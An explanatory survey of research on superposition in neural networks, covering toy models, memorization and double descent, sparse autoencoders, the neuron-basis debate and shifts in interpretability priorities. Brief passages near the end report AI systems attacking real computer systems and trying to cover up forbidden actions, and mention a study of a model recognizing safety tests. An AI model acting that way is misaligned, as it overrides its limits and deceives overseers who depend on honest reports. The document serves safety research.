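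Three correlated pairs do not fit into two dimensions in this way. When sparsity was high, the networks arranged them as a hexagon, with the features in each pair side by side. As the features became denser, each pair merged into a single direction, (a + b)/√2, and the network lost the difference between the two features. Principal component analysis (PCA) does the same when it keeps the directions along which data vary most and discards the rest. A larger network, with two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions, stored the features within each set in nearly perpendicular directions, while the two sets overlapped.

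In these experiments, overlap between correlated features is a second-best solution for networks without enough room. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found that overlap can also help. They trained the same kind of network on Wikipedia text, with each feature recording whether one of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, and the network stored them in overlapping directions, so the presence of one helped reconstruct the other. The network recovered more than half of the variance of "Beatles" in real passages, but reconstructed almost none of the word's value when no other word was active.

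The difference comes from the pattern of correlations. In the 2022 experiments with correlated pairs, every principal component carried substantial variance, so discarding some made partners indistinguishable. Correlations among thousands of words follow a smaller number of broad patterns, which a network can use to reconstruct individual words. This also requires smaller weights. The squared vector lengths total only m for a projection onto m principal components, compared with n for a network that gives each of n features a vector of length 1 and filters out interference. Accordingly, words with related meanings formed clear clusters in a network with 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and returned with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

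Prieto and colleagues therefore extend the earlier account without overturning it. In their 800-dimensional network, a linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 required a nonlinear one. The twelve months formed a circle in narrow networks, but their directions became closer to perpendicular as width increased, as the 2022 results would suggest. A circle alone is not evidence of superposition, however. Networks trained to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, also arrange those numbers in a circle, because they compute with sines and cosines.

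### Sudden jumps during training

Toy networks also change shape abruptly during training. Elhage and colleagues followed a network whose features all ended up in antipodal pairs. The dimensionality of some features stayed constant for long stretches and then jumped, and some features swapped places. The loss dropped suddenly at the same moments. The team suspected that the smooth loss curves of larger models consist of many such small jumps. Tom McGrath, who had found two minima in some versions of the two-feature case, suggested that networks jump from one minimum to another.

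Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, analysed the jumps for networks with two hidden dimensions and inputs with exactly one active feature. They proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points of the loss, where its slope is zero. Training slows down near such a point, which produces a plateau, and then moves on to an arrangement with a lower loss. With six features, for example, a pentagon that leaves one feature out has a loss of 0.069, compared with 0.048 for a hexagon. (Independent features did not form hexagons in Elhage and colleagues' networks, but their inputs could activate several features at once.)

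In Chen and colleagues' experiments, each time the loss dropped, the solution's estimated complexity rose. Their measure reflects how many parameters must take particular values. Moving from the pentagon to the hexagon fixes three more parameters, the sixth feature's two weights and its bias.

### Memorizing examples instead of features

In the 2022 experiments, the researchers could generate as many inputs as they needed. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained the same toy model on a fixed set of T examples to understand how a language model might memorize passages of text. Using one neuron for each passage would be very inefficient, but passages are well suited to superposition because no two occur at once.

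Each training example had 10,000 features with a sparsity of 0.999, so about ten were active. Every example was rescaled to length 1, and the network had two hidden dimensions so that the results were easy to plot. With few examples, the network treated each example as a feature. The directions of the actual features formed a confusing scatter, but the hidden vectors of the T training examples, hᵢ = WXᵢ, formed a regular polygon with T corners. Replacing the feature vectors in the formula for D with these hidden vectors gives the dimensionality of a training example, which was 2/T, as expected.

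This works because small sets of sparse examples hardly overlap. Two examples with ten active features each share a feature only about 1% of the time, so almost all pairs are perpendicular. Suppose that all pairs are and that the hidden vectors have length r. When the network reads out example i, the result contains that example with strength r² and each of its two neighbours on the polygon with strength r²·cos(2π/T). A negative bias must remove the neighbours and leave the correct example with strength 1, which requires

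r²(1 − cos(2π/T)) ≥ 1

The vectors' squared length r² must therefore be at least 1.4 for five examples and 46 for 30. With unlimited numerical precision, the network could memorize any number of perpendicular examples, but it would need ever larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. In the experiments, the vectors were longest at about 30 examples.

With large datasets, the networks instead stored five of the 10,000 features as a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. Each of the five had a dimensionality somewhat below 2/5, probably because the other 9,995 features kept small vectors that added up in the denominator of the dimensionality formula. At intermediate dataset sizes, neither the features nor the examples formed a clear shape, and the loss on new examples peaked.

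### Why more data can increase the test loss

In double descent, test loss falls, rises, and then falls again. Researchers usually observe this as they add parameters, but it can also occur as they add data. Belkin and colleagues introduced double descent to modern machine learning in 2019, although *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it to about three decades earlier. Errors in the training targets often contribute to the peak in test loss, because a network that can only just fit its data has to fit the errors too.

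The toy model has no such errors, since its targets are exact copies of its inputs. Henighan and colleagues attribute the peak to compression. A network with two hidden dimensions cannot fully reconstruct inputs with 10,000 features, and the part it cannot reconstruct acts as noise. They also found double descent in networks with more hidden dimensions, where either more data or more dimensions could increase the test loss. The effect was strongest when weight decay was weak. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear when researchers measure how language models improve with scale.

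Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, replicated the experiment with two hidden dimensions and found the same three regimes, but with different numbers.

| | Henighan and colleagues | Jermyn |
|---|---|---|
| Middle regime begins | about 700 examples | about 100 examples |
| Networks begin to learn features | 5,000 examples | 20,000 examples |
| Highest test loss | about 1.01 | up to 5,000 |

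The differences persisted when Jermyn repeated his runs. Neither he nor the original team could explain them, though the team suspected an unnoticed difference in training settings.

Jermyn also found that when networks start to learn features depends on how often those features occur. Networks learned features once each had appeared about ten times in the dataset. At a density of 0.001 this takes about 10,000 examples, which lies between the two thresholds in the table. The pattern was less clear in networks with more hidden dimensions. Changing the weight decay did not move the threshold, although it had seemed possible that weight decay eventually prevents the weights from growing enough to memorize more examples.

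In another test, Jermyn repeated a single example five times in a dataset of 30,000. The network stored this example alongside four features, in the place a fifth would normally have taken. One network can therefore store both memorized examples and general features.

Marius Hobbhahn used a tenth as many features and made each one ten times as frequent. He again found double descent, with the peak at datasets about ten times smaller, as Jermyn's rule predicts. The effect also appeared with other loss functions and with a ReLU between the layers.

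### What the middle regime turned out to be

The middle regime worried Anthropic's team because it might have been a counterexample to the idea that networks store features as directions in superposition. In *Circuits Updates — July 2023*, a collection of preliminary results, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan traced it to failed optimization. They trained networks with a variety of learning rates and found that memorizing gave the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, beyond which learning general features gave a lower loss.

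These networks also memorized differently as the dataset grew. Up to about 1,000 examples, almost all pairs of examples were perpendicular, and the network could store each example separately. In larger datasets, too many examples shared features for exact memorization, and the better-trained networks stored clusters of related examples instead. Anthropic's researchers concluded that superposition could explain the results at every dataset size. They attributed the earlier failures to the small number of hidden dimensions, which makes training difficult, and expected such failures to be much less common in more realistic models.

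The new figure of 500,000 examples is compatible with the earlier thresholds of 5,000 and 20,000. The earlier thresholds mark where training, with particular settings, started to end in general features, while the new figure marks where general features become the best available solution for the training data. Between these dataset sizes, training often arrived at general features even though memorizing would have given a lower training loss. Jermyn's rule of ten appearances also describes what training tends to find rather than the best solution, since each feature appears about 500 times in 500,000 examples.

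The correction also affects the peak in test loss, because the networks measured at the peak had not reached their best solutions. But poor optimization probably does not fully explain double descent, because Henighan and colleagues also observed it in networks with more than three hidden dimensions, where training gave much more consistent results.

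## How did superposition become the field's central obstacle, and does it hold in real models?

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition partly because they wanted to be able to say that a language model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. Testing cannot establish this, because a model that behaves well on every tested input may still behave badly on one nobody thought to test. They proposed listing all the model's features instead. With a complete list, researchers could check how the features connect and conclude that a harmful mechanism is absent from the whole model. The list would also cover dangers nobody had thought to look for.

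A model that represents the world will probably have a feature for deception, since the world contains deception. The team therefore hoped to make subtler claims, such as that certain circuits (groups of connected features that carry out a computation) don't include a deception feature.

### Why superposition prevents a complete list

If every feature in a layer lines up with a neuron, an analyst can find all the features by examining each neuron. The residual stream has no neurons to examine, but without superposition an analyst could still find its features one at a time. After finding a feature's direction, they would remove it from all activations and search what remains, until no dimensions were left.

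This procedure fails under superposition. Suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions as an equilateral triangle. Removing the first feature's direction leaves one dimension, in which the other two features point in opposite directions and look like the positive and negative values of a single feature. Removing that dimension leaves nothing, so the analyst finds only two directions for three features.

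Superposition also makes simpler methods unreliable. One way to look for deception is to compare a new activation vector with vectors recorded during known examples of deception. But neighbouring features in a pentagon have a cosine similarity of 0.31 even if they are unrelated, so some of the measured similarity may come from this overlap rather than from deception.

A researcher who knows all the feature directions can use compressed sensing to work out which few features are active. This turns the activations into those of a larger network without superposition. Elhage and colleagues therefore called any method of listing all features a "solution to superposition". Their toy networks used nearly perpendicular directions for features that occur together, so an analyst could perhaps ignore superposition within one narrow kind of text, but that would not be enough for a safety claim, which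 has to hold for every input.

### The argument spreads

In May 2023, Chris Olah explained in two informal notes why Anthropic's team was concentrating on superposition. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) distinguished it from composition, another way to represent many things with few neurons. Suppose a network has to represent objects in four colours and four shapes, using neurons that are either on or off. It needs 16 neurons if each combination has its own, but only eight with composition, which uses one for each colour and one for each shape. The densest code needs only four, because four neurons have 2⁴ = 16 patterns, enough to give each combination a different one.

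People can understand the compositional code by learning what its eight neurons mean. In the densest code, a later layer generally cannot pick out all the green objects with a linear function. Using more of one strategy also leaves less capacity for the other. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2ⁿ patterns, but m neurons have only 2ᵐ, so the network can store at most m such features. If only one feature is ever present at a time, it can store 2ᵐ features. Sparse features fall in between, because most combinations almost never occur and their patterns can be used for other features.

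In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) wrote that superposition was blocking much of the research he hoped to do next. Image models contain families of related features, such as detectors for curves at different angles, and he hoped that similar families would make the enormous number of features in language models manageable. Superposition hides these families, because interference is lowest when the overlapping features are unrelated. OpenAI had just shown that one language model could write explanations of another's neurons, but Olah expected that automating interpretability this way would also require solving superposition.

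He also repeated the safety argument that researchers could enumerate a complete set of features to support claims about all of a model's behaviour. He called this idea "vague" and "highly speculative", and it depended on finding ways to analyse very large models.

### Three ways out

Elhage and colleagues proposed three ways to deal with superposition: train models without it, find the overlapping directions in ordinary models, or combine the two.

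Toy Models of Superposition shows that superposition is easy to remove from toy models by penalizing the total size of the hidden activations, λ‖h‖₁, though this raises the loss. In a language model, the increase would probably be large. Such models know about people as little known as some of the paper's authors, who presumably come up far less than once in a million tokens, and features this rare gain the most from sharing dimensions. Training on inputs altered to mislead the network also reduced superposition in toy models, but eliminating it took alterations 80% as large as the inputs. SoLU had already shown that suppressed features can come back through another part of the network.

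Avoiding superposition might hurt performance less in a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its neurons into blocks called experts and uses only a few experts for each token. Such a model can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation, so fewer features have to share a neuron. Elhage and colleagues expected these models to have less superposition.

Finding the directions after training does not affect the model's performance at all. It is a sparse coding problem, like the one that Arora, Li and colleagues had solved for word vectors. Researchers record the activations of m neurons on d inputs as a matrix H, and look for two matrices whose product comes close to it:

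H ≈ AB

Each of the n rows of B is the direction of one feature, and A records how active each feature is on each input. The number of features n may be much larger than m, but most entries of A must be zero. Nobody knows n in advance. For a large language model, H might have millions of columns and billions of rows, and n might be a thousand times m.

The combined approach mildly penalizes superposition during training, then applies sparse coding to what remains. Training settles on the amount of superposition that gives the lowest loss, and near that point a small change in the amount hardly affects the loss. A mild penalty should therefore reduce superposition slightly while barely raising the loss, and make sparse coding easier.

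### Why researchers chose to find features after training

By May 2023, Anthropic's team had decided to look for features in ordinary trained models. According to its *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), several months of improvised experiments had given interesting but inconclusive results, and the team wanted a systematic, large-scale attempt. Sharkey and colleagues had already trained sparse autoencoders on real models, and Yun and colleagues had recovered many interpretable features from the residual streams of transformers. Jermyn and colleagues were exploring ways to encourage monosemantic neurons.

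A sparse autoencoder learns A and B together. One layer converts each activation vector into a long list of feature activities, a penalty keeps most of them at zero, and a second layer rebuilds the vector. Anthropic's team thought this method was more likely than other sparse coding methods to find only true features, but found it more fragile and more sensitive to its settings.

The team also looked for a way to choose n, the number of directions. The method misses features if n is too small and may split one feature into several if n is too large. They suggested choosing the factorization that takes the least information to describe. Adding directions increases the information needed, but it can also make A sparser, which reduces it. They tested this on artificial data with a known number of features, projected into 32 dimensions. Solutions with the correct number of features gave the best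 trade-off between reconstruction error and total information. Anthropic thought the same pattern in real data would be significant evidence that there are real features to find.

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues reported in *Towards Monosemanticity* that they had extracted features from a trained one-layer transformer. The model's neurons seemed much harder to interpret than these features. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders, and by July 2024 Anthropic had trained one that found 13 million features in a version of Claude.

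Even that list was far from complete. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah pointed out that it included features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude had also learned about individual coffee shops and street intersections. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, the model may have at least a hundred times as many features as the list. Olah compared the rare ones to dark matter, and thought that extracting features below a certain frequency might be effectively impossible without a breakthrough. This is a serious problem for the 2022 safety argument, which requires a complete list, because a dangerous mechanism that is active only in unusual circumstances could depend on the missing features.

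### Evidence from trained networks

In 2022, the case for superposition in real networks rested on their resemblance to toy models. In InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons rises in later layers. The toy results would predict this, since later layers detect more specific and therefore rarer features. In language models, the first MLP layer is extremely polysemantic, perhaps because it distinguishes many rare cases, such as the same word in different languages. Both observations fit the theory, but Elhage and colleagues knew of them beforehand, and each could have another cause.

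In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues looked for superposition more directly by training simple classifiers to detect features from the activations of a few neurons. Anthropic summarized their results as evidence that small sets of neurons represent low-level linguistic features in superposition.

Attention layers may use something similar to superposition. Anthropic's team trained small one-layer transformers on random sequences in which certain patterns of three tokens were unusually common. The team chose patterns that a single attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) could not handle together without errors. When there were more of these patterns than heads, the network spread each pattern over at least two heads. Studying one head in isolation could therefore be as misleading as studying one polysemantic neuron.

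Superposition may also contribute to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that cause large errors. Because of interference, every feature that overlaps with feature i slightly affects its reconstruction, so an attacker can make many small changes whose effects add up. If all feature vectors have length 1, the most effective alteration of size λ changes output i, before the ReLU, by

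λ·√(Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²) = λ/√Dᵢ

where Dᵢ is the feature's dimensionality. The squared error is therefore twice as large for a feature in an antipodal pair as for one with its own dimension, and 2.5 times as large for a feature in a pentagon.

Elhage and colleagues tested their toy networks on adversarial examples, altering each input by a tenth of the average input's size. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension, as the formula suggests. The result would also explain why models that resist such attacks tend to perform worse, since they would have to represent fewer features. But the team hesitated to apply it to real networks, because adversarial examples have other convincing explanations.

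### Other explanations for polysemantic neurons

Neurons may be polysemantic without superposition, because features can be perpendicular directions that don't line up with individual neurons. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* adds nonlinear representations as another possible cause. The difference between superposition and perpendicular features is crucial to the safety argument, because perpendicular features can never outnumber the dimensions and an analyst can remove them one at a time.

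In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata rejected the example that had introduced superposition to interpretability research, a car feature spread across dog neurons in InceptionV1. He and Olah had found it in 2019 and assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature from the dog neurons. Cammarata concluded that no later neuron does, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

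He then retrained InceptionV1 with architectural changes that help deep layers learn, without changing its size or training data. In the last layer, 99–100% of neurons were now easy to interpret, whereas he had found almost no interpretable ones there in the original network. He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, whereas the toy models would suggest that they combine unrelated things.

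This weakens part of the 2022 argument. If InceptionV1's late layers were polysemantic because features are rare, a better architecture trained on the same images should not have removed the polysemanticity so completely.

Cammarata also examined Qwen3-32B, an open language model, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary checks, about 90% of these had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. He thinks most apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons gradually extending to related things. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

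These percentages depend on what counts as one job and how far down the range of activations one looks. The same difficulty had made Anthropic's team doubt the SoLU ratings. Cammarata found mixture-of-experts models about as clean as ordinary ones, although Elhage and colleagues had expected a difference.

### Can neurons replace extracted features?

If neurons are this clean, researchers may not need a second network to extract features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, and used this to trace circuits through neurons. The directions a sparse autoencoder finds may also differ from the ones the model uses. Anthropic raised this concern in 2023, when it could not yet tell whether its factorizations showed the "fundamental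 truth" of a model or were just a convenient way to view it that might hide some features.

Hidden features could remain mainly in weak activations. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero for each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant computational role, although some were polysemantic. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

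Weak activations may still carry information even if removing them raises the average loss only slightly. Rare features are active on few inputs, so a model could lose many of them at once with little change in average loss.

The share of neurons a model needs also depends on which neurons are counted. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a short reply to Goodfire's work, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that Tigges and colleagues left one always-active expert untouched. Counting it raises the share of neurons they kept from about 8% to about 18%. The reply also covers 23 open models, using the same 2.9% rise in loss for each. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. An analyst therefore has far more neurons to follow in the largest model, although this does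 not make individual neurons less interpretable.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to questions about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is evidence against the arrangement in the absolute-value toy networks, where a shared neuron affected the outputs of all its features whenever it fired.

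None of these results rules out superposition in the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that it probably occurs there, where the need for compression is much greater, but not among MLP neurons. Using superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and she doubts that correcting the errors would be worthwhile. She also cites a method for splitting a model's weights into components, which found fewer active components than there are MLP neurons. Her view fits the toy results on storage and the findings on neurons, but the evidence for it is indirect. If she is right, researchers could return to listing neurons, at least for the computation in MLP layers.

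### How researchers rank the problem now

Superposition had stopped being the main obstacle well before the 2026 studies of neurons. In July 2024, Olah wrote that a year earlier he would have called it the most important open problem, but that sparse autoencoders had since brought significant progress. He saw five further hurdles, but these blocked one another less than superposition had blocked other work, so researchers could tackle them in parallel while starting to study whole networks.

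Some teams then moved away from the goal of complete understanding. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that directly affect the safety of advanced AI. The team would measure its progress by experiment. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said the decision had been partly influenced by Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognizes safety tests.

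Anthropic's team, which had made the original case for listing every feature, changed course over the following year. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the team's former aim as understanding models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. The team now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only a model's text may miss signs of trouble. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. To find out, they have to identify the activations relevant to a particular incident, which they can do without a complete list of features.
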